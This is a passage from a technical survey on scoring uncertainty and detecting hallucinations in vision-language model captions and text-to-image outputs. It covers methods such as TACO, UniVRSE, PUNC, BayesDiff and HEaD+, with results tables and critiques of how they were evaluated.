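10 to 0: −1 × ln 1 = 0

6 to 4: −0.6 × ln 0.6 − 0.4 × ln 0.4 = 0.67

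The maximum score for two possible answers is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so the bowl's score is nearly as high as possible. A reader who starts with the highest score finds the error immediately.

However, entropy measures only how much the answers vary, so ten "no" answers about the bowl would also score 0, even though the model would have contradicted its own caption every time. For yes-or-no questions, the share of "no" answers is a better score. It is 0.4 in the example and would be 1 if all ten answers were "no".

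Ten answers are also a small sample. A model that says "no" 20% of the time will give ten "yes" answers in a row about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Repeating the same yes-or-no question tends to produce too little variation, so most methods change the wording or the image between answers.

### TACO: changing the wording

Liu, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Object Hallucinations with Verified Atomic Confidence Estimation*, rephrase the questions. Their method, TACO, has four stages:

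1. A language model splits the VLM's answer into single facts about objects, attributes and relations, and writes a yes-or-no question for each.
2. The language model rephrases each question nine times without changing the names of objects.
3. The VLM answers the questions, and a program computes a confidence for each fact.
4. The language model, which doesn't see the image, corrects the original answer accordingly.

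One version, TACO-S, measures confidence as the share of answers that agree with the majority, so it works with closed models. TACO-F also needs each answer's probability. It adds up the probabilities of the matching answers and divides by the total number of answers. Suppose the six "yes" answers about the bowl each have a probability of 0.55 and the four "no" answers each have 0.95. "Yes" then scores 0.33 and "no" scores 0.38, so TACO-F would remove the bowl, while TACO-S would keep it.

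On AMBER's image descriptions, TACO-S reduced hallucinations in all three VLMs, at a small cost in real objects:

| VLM | Answers with a hallucination | Real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.5% → 29.1% | 51.1% → 48.5% |
| CogVLM2 | 50.9% → 36.6% | 61.9% → 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.8% → 28.4% | 63.3% → 61.9% |

The results on POPE's yes-or-no questions are less consistent. With TACO-F, LLaVA's accuracy on the adversarial version rose from 79.6% to 84.9%. CogVLM2's rose only from 84.8% to 85.6%, and on the random version it fell from 88.5% to 87.4%. With CogVLM2, TACO did worse on every version of POPE than visual contrastive decoding, which adjusts a model's token probabilities by comparing them with those for a distorted image.

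Rephrasing accounts for part of the gain. Without it, LLaVA's accuracy on the adversarial questions was 81.7%. But on random objects, LLaVA improved from 83.5% to 89.0% even without rephrasing. Splitting can't explain this improvement, because POPE's questions are already single yes-or-no questions. One possible cause is that TACO-F picks the more probable answer, while the baseline samples an answer according to the probabilities.

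These experiments measure how well TACO corrects answers, which is only indirect evidence that its confidence can be used to find errors. Liu and colleagues show that rephrased questions produce more disagreement when the majority answer is wrong, with p-values below 10⁻²⁰. But with thousands of questions, even a slight difference can produce a tiny p-value, and they report no AUROC.

### UniVRSE: changing the image

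*UniVRSE* (Liao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests detection directly on chest X-ray reports. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, splits each report into claims and writes a question that each claim would answer. The medical VLM then answers each question ten times with the original image and again with a noisy copy. Small crops, rotations and brightness changes add further variety.

A program groups the answers by meaning, as for semantic entropy, and gets one probability distribution P for the original image and another, P′, for the noisy one. With the default settings, it combines them as

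Q = softmax(2P − P′)

where softmax turns any list of numbers into probabilities that sum to 1. The claim's score is the entropy of Q. The reasoning is the same as for VAUQ: an answer based on habit should barely change when noise hides the evidence.

Suppose all ten answers agree for the original image. If the answers for the noisy image split 5 to 5, the score is 0.37. If they split 9 to 1, the image mattered less, and the score rises to 0.54. Plain semantic entropy would be 0 in both cases. But if all ten answers also agree for the noisy image, there is only one group, and the score falls to 0. The formula gives its lowest score to the answer that depends least on the image, so UniVRSE will miss the bowl if the model reports it whatever the picture looks like.

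To test the method, Liao and colleagues label every claim using a measure called ALFA, in which DeepSeek-V3 splits the reference report into facts and compares them with the VLM's claims. Each claim counts as matched, hallucinated or extraneous (adding something the reference doesn't mention). In a manual check, ALFA's labels were right for 99 of 100 answers to questions about radiology images and 93 of 100 about pathology images.

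ALFA compares text with text, so it can't confirm a true finding that the radiologist left out. This limitation matters for reports, since half of the claims by MedGemma, one of the three VLMs tested, were extraneous on the CheXpert Plus dataset. The manual check covered only short answers.

The table gives the AUROC for individual claims in 234 reports from CheXpert Plus and 590 from IU-Xray. Cross-checking measures agreement with other VLMs. RadFlag uses the share of sampled answers that agree with the original claim, so it needs no probabilities.

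| Score | CheXpert Plus, MedGemma | CheXpert Plus, LLaVA-Med | CheXpert Plus, HuatuoGPT | IU-Xray, MedGemma | IU-Xray, LLaVA-Med | IU-Xray, HuatuoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum token entropy | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Cross-checking | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| RadFlag | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
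| UniVRSE | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

UniVRSE scores highest in every comparison, but it usually beats semantic entropy by only about 0.02. Results depend much more on the dataset than on the method. On CheXpert Plus, no score is good enough for a doctor to use in deciding which claims to trust.

Most of the gain comes from the noisy image. On 200 short-answer questions about radiology images, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.719. Adding only small crops and rotations didn't change that, adding only the comparison with a noisy image raised it to 0.744, and adding both raised it to 0.763. Liao and colleagues chose the best noise level using the same questions, so 0.763 is probably a little too high. *VLM-UQBench* (2026), a benchmark for uncertainty methods, also suggests that varying the input alone isn't enough. It found that VL-Uncertainty, which alters both image and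 question, mostly did worse than plain semantic entropy.

UniVRSE is only partly suited to closed models, because it weights answers by their probabilities. A developer could count answers instead, but Liao and colleagues don't test this.

### Looking again at uncertain claims

In December 2025, Sanogo and Ardiccioni (2025), in *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence*, proposed using uncertainty to decide which claims to re-examine. Their score combines four signals:

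u = 0.30 × token entropy + 0.25 × attention spread + 0.25 × disagreement between samples + 0.20 × share of hedging words

If u exceeds 0.3, the program finds parts of the image that received little attention, enlarges them and queries the VLM about the claim again, for example with "Is a fork visible in this part of the table?" It then removes, changes or hedges the claim based on the answers, and repeats the process up to three times. The program needs attention weights and token probabilities, so it doesn't work with closed models.

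With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions rose from 75.9% to 80.6%. When the program chose at random what to re-examine, accuracy was 77.2%, which suggests the uncertainty score helps. Accuracy was 78.1% without enlarged crops and 79.4% without the disagreement signal. On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open-ended questions, the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 38.5% to 28.7%.

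However, the baseline is suspiciously weak. Liu and colleagues measured 85.2% for the same model on the same POPE version with direct prompting, which is higher than Sanogo and Ardiccioni's accuracy even after correction. Sanogo and Ardiccioni's baseline answered "yes" 68% of the time, although that is the correct answer to only half of the questions. The framework may mainly have reduced this bias.

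The score is also less fine-grained than it appears, because three of the four signals in the published formulas are averages over the whole response. Only attention spread differs between claims. The experiments don't include an AUROC for the combined score, so they don't show how well it identifies which claims are wrong.

### Facts that are not in the picture

A caption might give a church's date as 1720, or name the maker of a kettle with no visible logo. To get such a claim right, a model must recognise the object and then retrieve a fact about it. The image helps only with recognition. The fact comes from what the model learned in training, so asking ten times draws on the same stored association each time.

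If noise in the image prevents the model from recognising the church, its answer about the date may change. A wrong date would then look well grounded, because the answer depended on the image.

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) separate failures to recognise a subject from failures to know facts about it in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*. They asked four open-weight VLMs 6,979 questions about famous people, landmarks, logos, paintings and species, leaving out questions that any of the models could answer from a blank picture. A model counted as recognising the subject if it said "yes" to the right name and "no" to three wrong ones. One model placed Mukden Palace in Beijing because it mistook the building for the Forbidden City. Another model recognised a pale tussock moth but gave the wrong continent for its habitat.

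Missing knowledge was usually the most common failure. In 51% to 64% of cases for species and about 37% for the other subjects, the models recognised the subject but still gave a wrong answer when the question named it. Recognition failures made up 6% to 26%.

Vo and colleagues also tested whether the uncertainty of the final answer reveals either failure. The table gives the average AUPRC, whose chance level is the share of positive cases. The middle column shows the best of several uncertainty scores for each model, chosen after seeing the results. The trained detectors use the model's internal vectors from before it answers.

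| Distinction | Chance | Best uncertainty score | Best trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject recognised or not | 0.745 | 0.777 | 0.867 |
| Answer right or wrong, subject recognised | 0.296 | 0.314 | 0.627 |

Uncertainty barely beats chance in either row. The trained detectors do much better, so the models' internal vectors contain information about coming errors that the uncertainty scores don't capture. These tests cover whole short answers and don't re-ask individual claims, so they don't show how much worse re-asking works for knowledge than for visible details. Sanogo and Ardiccioni's corrections brought an improvement of 12.2 percentage points for attributes but 5.4 for relations, which they consider more a matter of interpretation. They also list world-knowledge errors among the failures that enlarging the image can't fix.

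Experiments with text-only models show why an error that a model repeats looks certain. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on such errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. This follows almost directly from the definition, since unanimous answers have an entropy of 0 whether they are right or wrong. More worryingly, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones. Resampling may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

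A second model can help catch errors that the first repeats across samples. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Visual errors may overlap more between models, as the shared failures in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* suggest.

Retrieval, or looking up documents or similar images, is the more direct remedy for claims that can't be checked against the image. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict when retrieval is worthwhile in *Detecting Knowledge Boundary of Vision Large Language Models by Sampling-Based Inference*. They sampled 30 answers per training question and had a language model grade each against the known answer. The labels reflect how often the VLM was right, so a question that gets the same wrong answer in all 30 samples counts as a gap in its knowledge.

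On a mixture of six datasets, Qwen-VL-7B-Chat scored 34.4 out of 100 without retrieval, 38.6 with retrieval for every question, and 39.9 when the trained model requested retrieval for about half of them. Constant retrieval scored higher on a simpler measure based on matching words, at 32.4 against 31.0. For plain captioning, retrieval lowered the score from 50.1 to 30.4. When the researchers asked the VLM itself whether it needed to search, it requested retrieval for only 13% of the mixed questions.

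A claim's content is a better guide to whether it needs retrieval than how often the sampled answers agree. If a careful person couldn't check the claim from the photo alone, ten matching answers shouldn't count as confirmation.

### Leading questions and shared mistakes

Re-asking can also fail on visible things if the question suggests the answer. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PVFH-Bench* with 258 COCO photos. For each photo, they chose a visible object and an absent one that looks similar, such as a newspaper and a magazine. The table gives the accuracy averaged over ten VLMs, including results for five of them in reasoning mode. For absent objects, any answer that did not accept that the object was there counted as correct.

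| Type of question | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether a visible object is there | Is there a newspaper? | 97% |
| Asks whether an absent lookalike is there | Is there a magazine? | 78% |
| Assumes a random absent object | Is the television on the left or the right? | 73% |
| Assumes an absent lookalike | Is the magazine on the left or the right? | 44% |

Reasoning lowered the five models' average accuracy on the last type from 61% to 40%, apparently because they built on the false assumption.

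A question such as "What is in the bowl on the table?" could therefore get ten confident replies of "fruit" when there is no bowl. UniVRSE is vulnerable to this because it writes questions whose expected answer is the claim. A safer program first asks whether the object exists, and asks about its colour or contents only if the answer is yes. It could also ask for a neutral description of the table and compare that with the claim. *Describe, Don't Ask* (2026) gives examples in which a VLM trained on such descriptions rejected false assumptions that similar models trained on questions accepted.

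Models can favour one answer even when the question is a plain yes-or-no. On HallusionBench, a set of deliberately difficult questions, LLaVA's share of "yes" answers was 12 percentage points too high and CogVLM2's was 17 points too high. TACO-S removed LLaVA's bias but left CogVLM2's share 7 points too low. The direction of the bias varies between models. In text-only tests with 37,975 question variations, Braun's *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found a tendency towards "no" in English.

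Asking the negative version of a question is a poor check, since Liu and colleagues found that LLaVA and CogVLM2 often misinterpret questions such as "Isn't there a ball in the image?" The wrong names that Vo and colleagues included are a better control. A program could query the model about a vase and a laptop as well as the bowl. If the model answers "yes" to all three, its answer is weak evidence that the bowl is there.

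Additional samples help less if they share errors. If every pair of answers has a correlation of ρ, then n answers contain as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, ten answers are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. Rephrasing can reduce errors caused by a particular wording, but every version still goes to the same model with the same training.

Finally, the question may not test the claim. If the kitchen had three chairs, "yes" would be a defensible answer to "Are there two chairs?", because there are at least two. "How many chairs are there?" is a better test. TACO also removes negations from its questions, so the claim that a table has no cloth becomes "Is there a cloth on the table?" A "no" then supports the claim, but a program that counts "yes" answers as support would treat it as evidence against the claim.

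### Calls per answer

The number of model calls grows with the number of claims, m. The table excludes the call that generates the original caption and assumes nine questions per claim for TACO.

| Method | Calls to the VLM | Calls to a language model | VLM calls for the kitchen caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(true) for each claim | m | 1 to split the text | 4 |
| Semantic entropy for each claim, ten samples | 10m | At least 2 | 40 |
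| TACO | 9m | m + 2 | 36 |
| UniVRSE | 20m | At least 2 | 80 |
| Sanogo and Ardiccioni, two rounds | 7 | None listed | 7 |

A detailed description with 20 claims would need 180 VLM calls and 22 language-model calls with TACO, or 400 VLM calls with UniVRSE. Many of these calls can run in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. Sanogo and Ardiccioni report about 8 seconds per answer instead of 3. They count seven extra calls, three for samples and four for crops, but the third round allowed in their experiments adds at least two more.

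A system could make fewer calls by re-asking only the claims flagged by a score that needs less compute, but it would miss confident errors that a reworded question might have exposed.

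## Scoring the parts of a generated image

A captioning model assigns a probability to each word, but an image generator assigns none to the claims in its prompt, such as the three birds in "a red bicycle against a blue door, three birds on the roof". A score for that claim must come from differences between several generated images, signals inside the generator, or another model that examines the image.

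Generators that build an image token by token assign probabilities to their output, but each token describes the look of a small patch. In *Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation*, Franchi, Nguyen Trong and colleagues (2024) point out that such values are hard to relate to meaning, because a change in brightness or contrast can affect them strongly without changing what the picture shows. Suppose a prompt asks for three birds on a tiled roof and the image has only two. Token entropy could be high all over the roof, where many slightly different tiles would fit, and low where the third bird should be, if the generator assigns high probability to more tiles there.

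### Comparing several images from one prompt

The simplest test is to generate two images from the same prompt and measure how much their pixels differ. Much of that difference is harmless. In an example from Franchi and colleagues, swapping a zebra's black and white stripes changes the pixels a lot, but the image still shows a normal zebra.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-o*, compare meanings instead. Their method extends semantic entropy to images:

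1. A program rewords the prompt several times, with larger changes each time.
2. The generator draws an image for each version.
3. A captioning model describes each image.
4. A language model groups the descriptions by meaning. The score is the entropy over the groups, divided by the highest value possible for that number of images.

Uncertainty-o detected hallucinated images with an AUROC of 0.595 when Stable Diffusion generated them from prompts in Flickr, a collection of captioned photographs. A version of semantic entropy adapted to images reached 0.508, which is close to chance. Uncertainty-o did somewhat better on three image-to-text tasks, scoring 0.64 to 0.68.

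The weak result may be partly due to differences between pictures that the prompt allows. If one description mentions sparrows and another crows, they can be put in different groups even though both pictures match the prompt. A program could avoid this by checking one claim at a time. Suppose a VLM correctly counts the birds in ten pictures of the bicycle scene and finds three birds in four pictures and two birds in the other six. The entropy of the counts is 0.67, whatever the species.

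Even then, the score applies to the prompt, so it is the same for all ten pictures. It indicates that the generator has trouble with three birds, but not which six pictures are wrong. As with repeated yes-or-no questions, the share of pictures that satisfy the claim is more useful than the entropy, which would be 0 even if all ten pictures had two birds.

Generators fail repeatedly on the same prompts. In *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models*, Betti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026) report that when a prompt named four objects, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew all of them in only 27% of images. If each attempt had an independent 27% chance, about 97% of prompts would produce at least one complete image in eleven attempts. Only 80% did, so some prompts must be much harder than others. Generating more images is a poor remedy for the harder prompts, and agreement between those images is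 weak evidence that they are correct.

### Describing one image and comparing it with the prompt

PUNC, the method that Franchi and colleagues propose, needs only one image. A VLM describes the image, and a program measures how similar the description is to the prompt, using recall and precision. Recall is the share of the prompt's content that appears in the description, and precision is the share of the description's content that appears in the prompt. If the description of the bicycle picture mentions a red bicycle, a blue door, two birds, a roof, a window and a flowerpot, it includes three of the prompt's four elements (bicycle, door and roof), so recall is 0.75. Those three are half of the description's six elements, so precision is 0.5.

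Franchi and colleagues use low recall as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, because a generator that hasn't learned a concept will fail to draw it. They use low precision as a sign of aleatoric uncertainty, because the generator has to fill in the details that a vague prompt leaves out. They approximate precision and recall either by matching words or with BERTScore, which compares vectors from a language model.

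The tests of PUNC used up to four generators and 20,000 detailed prompts about everyday subjects. They also used prompts that should cause uncertainty, either because they described unfamiliar kinds of pictures or because they were vague, such as "An image of" followed by the name of an object. The table gives the average AUROC for telling these prompts from the detailed everyday ones. PUNC's figures use recall for the unfamiliar kinds of pictures and precision for the vague prompts.

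| Score | Microscope images | Remote sensing | Textures | Vague prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two images, difference in pixels | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Two images, perceptual difference | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| PUNC, matching words | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| PUNC, BERTScore | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

PUNC clearly detects two of the three unfamiliar subjects. Comparing two images often does worse than guessing, which means pictures of an unfamiliar subject tend to resemble each other more than pictures of a familiar one do.

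The perfect score on vague prompts is less impressive than it looks, because counting the words in the prompt might have worked just as well. "An image of a zebra" has five words, so nearly any full description of the picture will contain many words that the prompt lacks.

More importantly, the labels describe the prompts, so the test doesn't show whether PUNC can tell a correct picture from a wrong one. Word matching seems badly suited to telling them apart. The bicycle prompt has twelve words, and a description that repeats all of them except "three" has a recall of 0.92. So does a description of a correct picture that says "bike" instead of "bicycle". In the published formula, the VLM also sees the original prompt, so it may repeat "three birds" from there. Hiding the prompt from the VLM would address this, and checking separate claims would address the problem with word matching.

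### Uncertainty about the generator's weights

Images from the same prompt differ because each starts from different random noise. *BayesDiff* (Kou, Gan and colleagues, 2023) instead keeps the noise fixed and varies the generator, by treating the weights in the last layer of the network as uncertain. Each weight gets a bell curve centred on its trained value, and the curve is wider the less closely the training data determined the weight. The noise that the network predicts for each pixel then has a variance as well as a value.

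A program carries this variance through the denoising steps. In DDIM, a common denoising procedure, each step has the form xₜ₋₁ = a xₜ + b εₜ, where xₜ is the current state of the image, εₜ is the predicted noise, and a and b are known numbers. The variance therefore changes as follows:

Var(xₜ₋₁) = a² Var(xₜ) + 2ab Cov(xₜ, εₜ) + b² Var(εₜ)

The variance starts at 0, and after the last step the program has a value for every pixel. Kou and colleagues estimate the covariance from ten samples and skip the variance calculation for most steps, which keeps the total time to no more than twice that of ordinary generation.

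The maps suggest that this uncertainty also reflects harmless variety, even though it comes from limited training data. In pictures from Stable Diffusion, uncertainty is highest along the outlines of objects, and in portraits it is highest at the eyes, nose and mouth. Images with higher total uncertainty are also more diverse as a group.

Suppose a prompt asks for three dark birds against a bright sky, the image shows only two, and versions of it are generated with slightly different model weights. Brightness is 0 for bird and 1 for sky. If the edge of a bird moves between versions, so that a pixel there belongs to the bird in half of them, that pixel has a variance of 0.25, the highest possible on this scale, even though the bird is correct. Where the third bird should have been, every version may show the same sky, with a variance of 0. A map of pixel variance would then highlight the edges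 of the two correct birds and leave the error blank.

Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, use the same bell curves but compare content instead of pixels. They sample five sets of weights and redraw the image with each from the same noise. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, then turns each version into a list of features. If vⱼ is the variance of feature j across the versions, and σ² is a small constant, the score is

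u = ½ Σⱼ log(vⱼ + σ²) + constant

Both papers evaluate their scores by discarding images. Jazbec and colleagues generated 12,000 images with each of two models, kept the 10,000 with the lowest uncertainty, and computed FID, which measures how much a set of generated images differs from real ones, so lower is better. The realism score in the last row measures how close an image is to real photographs and does not use uncertainty estimates.

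| How the 10,000 images were chosen | FID, ADM model | FID, U-ViT model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.31 | 9.46 |
| BayesDiff | 11.20 | 9.16 |
| Generative uncertainty | 10.14 | 7.89 |
| Realism score | 9.76 | 8.24 |

Comparing features works much better than comparing pixels. When Jazbec and colleagues computed their score from pixels, it mostly separated cluttered backgrounds from plain ones, as BayesDiff does. Their method normally adds 250 runs of the network to the 50 needed to generate the image, but a single redraw with half the steps added only 25 runs and still gave an FID of 10.36 on ADM.

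These results concern visual quality. Because FID describes a whole set of images, they don't show how often a flagged image is bad. The two generators in the table also generate images from a class name, such as "black swan", instead of a full prompt. A sharp, typical image of two birds on a roof could have low generative uncertainty even if the prompt specified three.

### Predictions that keep changing

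In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) study generated images that could not have come from the training data. They trained a diffusion model on small black-and-white pictures with three columns. A triangle could appear only in the first column, a square only in the second and a pentagon only in the third, each with a probability of one half. About 5% of the pictures the model generated broke this rule, for example by containing two squares.

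Aithal and colleagues' explanation is that the model blends neighbouring types of example, or modes. In a simpler experiment, they used numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3, and the model sometimes produced values between the clusters. To avoid these values, the denoising rule must change abruptly at the boundary between two clusters, but the network learns a gradual change. When they replaced the learned rule with the exact one, the model stopped producing these values.

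A sample caught between modes tends to be unstable, and this provides a score. At every denoising step, the predicted noise implies a guess at the finished image, x̂₀. The score is the variance of that guess over n chosen steps:

(1/n) Σₜ (x̂₀ at step t − average x̂₀)²

In the experiment with shapes, a cut-off on this variance removed 95% of the impossible pictures and kept 95% of the others. But only 5% of the pictures were impossible, so about half of the pictures it removed would have been possible ones (each half is about 4.75% of all pictures).

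Aithal and colleagues also trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands and labelled about 130 of the images it generated by counting fingers. Filtering by the score removed 80% of the hands with missing or extra fingers and kept 81% of the normal ones. Of these internal scores, this one has the best evidence that it can detect a specific visible error, although the test was small and every training photo had a plain white background. Users also have to choose which steps to include in the score for each type of data. The last 15 to 20 steps worked for the numbers, but the shapes required a much earlier window.

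These models had no prompts, and a hallucination was anything that the training data ruled out. A hand with six fingers is a hallucination by that definition, but two birds on a roof are not. The variance might therefore help detect impossible anatomy in text-to-image output, but there is little reason to expect it to detect a realistic picture that doesn't match its prompt.

### Missing objects and cross-attention

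Cross-attention is more closely tied to the prompt than other signals inside the generator. It determines how much each word influences each part of the image, so a program can extract a map for "bicycle" and another for "birds" at every denoising step. *Attention Overlap Is Responsible for The Entity Missing Problem* (2024) examines three signs that an object will be missing: weak attention, widely spread attention, and overlap between the maps of different objects. It found that measures of overlap were highly predictive. If the maps for "cat" and "dog" cover the same area, the two words may compete for it and only one animal may appear.

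Betti and colleagues use this kind of signal in a detector called HEaD+. GPT-3.5 first lists the objects in the prompt. Partway through denoising, a trained network predicts whether each object will be present in the finished image, using the object's attention map, its name as a CLIP vector, and a preview of the finished image computed from the current state. If the network predicts that any object will be missing, the generator starts again from different noise.

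The training data was about 45,000 images from 4,100 prompts, labeled by an object detector called OWLv2. At step 5 of 50, HEaD+ stopped 50% of the incomplete images and let 90% of the complete ones continue. At step 25, these figures were 77% and 93%. Checking earlier misses more incomplete images but saves more time. In simulations that ran until a complete image appeared, HEaD+ saved 38% of the time when it checked at step 5 and 14% when it checked at step 25.

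Removing one input at a time shows where the information comes from:

| Inputs at step 25 | Incomplete images stopped | Complete images continued |
|---|---|---|
| Name and attention map | 62% | 94% |
| Name and preview | 75% | 91% |
| Attention map and preview | 34% | 95% |
| All three | 77% | 93% |

The attention map is useful when there is no preview, but adds only about two percentage points to each figure when there is one. HEaD+ therefore works largely like a verifier that checks the image before it is finished.

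HEaD+ also improved the output of several generators. With prompts that named five objects, the share of images with at least four of them rose from 12% to 20% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 43% to 52% for PixArt-α. But HEaD+ could restart up to five times for each image, so even a weak detector would probably have brought some improvement. OWLv2 also scored these final images, so the detector and the test may share its errors.

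HEaD+ checks each object separately, which suits locating errors, but it checks only whether the object is present. It should therefore pass the bicycle picture with two birds even if the prompt asked for a different number. Betti and colleagues also extend the network to predict the centre of each object, so that a program can check requirements such as "left of" or "above". Checking counts and colours would need further training.

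*Diffusion Probe* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests newer generators. It trains a small network to predict an image's final ImageReward score, an automatic estimate of human preference, from the attention maps at an early step. In some examples, the map of a missing or badly drawn object was scattered instead of concentrated in one place. At step 5 of 25, the AUROC for separating good from bad images was 0.86 for SDXL, 0.88 for FLUX and 0.84 for Qwen-Image. At step 1 it was only 0.53 to 0.67.

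These figures are high, but the network may be predicting partly from the prompt. If complicated prompts usually lead to low scores, it can do well by recognising them, without distinguishing a good image from a bad one for the same prompt. Cui and colleagues tested this narrower task by using the predictions to choose among ten starting points for the same prompt. ImageReward rose from 0.71 to 0.82 for SDXL but only from 1.02 to 1.06 for FLUX. The method also combines the maps for all the words into one number for the image. A version trained on labels for individual objects could keep the maps separate, as HEaD+ does.

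### A verifier's probability for each claim

A verifier looks at the finished image, so it works with commercial generators whose internal signals are out of reach. It also brings back the probabilities that the generator lacks. A program shows a VLM the picture, asks whether there are three birds on the roof, and reads the probability of "yes":

score = p("yes" | image, question about the claim)

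This resembles P(true), except that one model evaluates another's output. The benchmark T2I-CompBench scores attributes and relations this way, as Qin, Cheng and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluating Hallucination in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. VQAScore, another measure of how well an image matches its text, comes from asking a model whether the picture shows the whole prompt. The same question can be asked about a single claim.

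The probability describes the verifier's uncertainty about the picture, and a careful interpretation also depends on how often the generator makes the error. Suppose four in ten images from the bicycle prompt show three birds. The verifier says "yes" to 90% of correct images and 20% of incorrect ones. After a "yes", the chance that the picture is correct is

0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 75%

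After a "no", the probability that the picture has the right number of birds is 0.04 / 0.52, or about 8%. Either verdict moves the estimate far from 40%, but a quarter of the pictures that pass still have the wrong number of birds.

This calculation also connects a verifier with the variation between images. If nobody has counted the birds by hand, a program can have the verifier check a batch of images from the prompt. In this example, it would say "yes" to 48% of them. Anyone who knows its two error rates can recover the true share:

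(0.48 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 40%

The batch is needed to show how difficult the claim is for the generator, and the verdict on a particular picture is then needed to show whether that picture is likely to be one of the failures.

A verifier that often confuses two birds with three is much less useful. If it output "yes" for 60% of the incorrect images, a "yes" would raise the chance that an image is correct only from 40% to 50%. This is a realistic concern, since miscounting was one of the main causes of error when Kelly and colleagues tested recent VLMs.

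As with errors in captions, flags become less reliable when errors are rarer. If the verifier still says "no" to 80% of wrong pictures and 10% of correct ones, but the generator draws three birds correctly 95% of the time, only about 30% of the pictures that get a "no" would be wrong (0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, compared with 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 for false alarms). A verifier would need very few false alarms to be worth using for simple requests to a strong generator.

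Qin and colleagues compared several automatic scores with human ratings of 12,000 images from three versions of Stable Diffusion. The correlation was 0.14 for CLIP-Score, 0.24 for T2I-CompBench's measures, and 0.26 for their own method, GraphQA, with GPT-4. All three correlations are weak, and the models used to examine the pictures were much weaker than current VLMs, so the ranking is more informative than the values. Scores that check specific content correlated slightly better with human ratings than those that compare the picture and prompt as a whole, such as CLIP-Score.

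### Matching a region to a claim

To find the region that an editing tool should redraw for an object, a program can use an object detector, which works with any generator. If the generator is open, the program can instead take the area where the object's word has the most cross-attention.

GraphQA is an example of the second option. A detector finds the objects, and a VLM describes the colour, shape and texture of each one from a separate crop. The VLM also compares crops to describe how objects interact, while a program calculates their relative positions from the coordinates. The result is a graph with a node for each object and attribute. A language model uses this graph to answer questions about the prompt, without seeing the picture. If the answer about the door is wrong, the program can trace it back to the door's node and crop.

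Averaging pixel uncertainty over each region would produce misleading comparisons between objects of different sizes. Suppose all of an object's uncertainty lies in its outermost ring of pixels, in line with the outlines in BayesDiff's maps. That ring contains 36% of the pixels in a bird of 10 by 10 pixels, but only 4% of those in a door of 100 by 100 pixels. The bird's average uncertainty would be about nine times the door's simply because the bird is smaller.

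Comparing features would be a better starting point. A program could redraw the picture several times with slightly different model weights, find and crop the door in each version, and compare the features of the crops. If the door is blue in some versions and green in others, its uncertainty score should rise, while changes to the birds would not affect it. Jazbec and colleagues compute features only for whole images, so using crops would need separate tests. The method would also miss a door that is wrongly green in every version, because detecting that error requires a comparison with the prompt.

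When an object is missing, the best region to use is the place where the prompt puts it, such as the roof in "three birds on the roof". The program can crop the roof, have the verifier count the birds there, and mark the whole roof for editing if the number is wrong. If the prompt gives no location, the claim should get a warning without a region, because an arbitrary region would suggest more precision than the evidence supports.

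### Objects nobody asked for

Qin and colleagues found that generators often add things the prompt doesn't mention. A request for a table, for example, tends to produce chairs and cutlery as well. GraphQA can detect such additions because it builds its graph from the image, but deciding which of them are errors is harder. Human raters could not agree, so Qin and colleagues abandoned automatic scoring and analysed the additions only qualitatively.

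Variation between images doesn't show whether an added object is an error either. Even if the generator adds chairs to all ten pictures of a table, the user may want the table alone. A cat that appears in only one of the ten may be a harmless detail. Both additions would lower PUNC's precision.

Some additions conflict with the prompt, such as a chair when the user asked for an empty room, or a second bicycle when the user asked for exactly one. A detector could report these as errors and list the other additions as "not requested", without a probability of error. That seems better than a single score, since the disagreement is about what the user wanted, and a more accurate reading of the picture would not resolve it.

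### Factual errors in images

A picture can match every word of the prompt and still contradict established knowledge. The survey by Chen and colleagues includes a generated image of a laser beam that enters glass without bending and reflects at the wrong angle. In another example, a generator given a prompt for a chest X-ray produced an abdominal one. Chen and colleagues note that image generation research has paid little attention to errors in specialised fields, and that researchers mostly judge synthetic medical images with general measures such as FID. These measures can't show that a particular organ is wrong.

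Claims taken from the prompt are not enough to detect these errors. The words "a laser beam entering a block of glass" don't mention refraction, so someone must add the claim that the beam should bend. I-HallA and T2I-FactualBench, two benchmarks for factual accuracy in generated images, rely on questions about the picture. A question helps only if its author knew the relevant fact and the verifier can see the detail clearly enough to answer.

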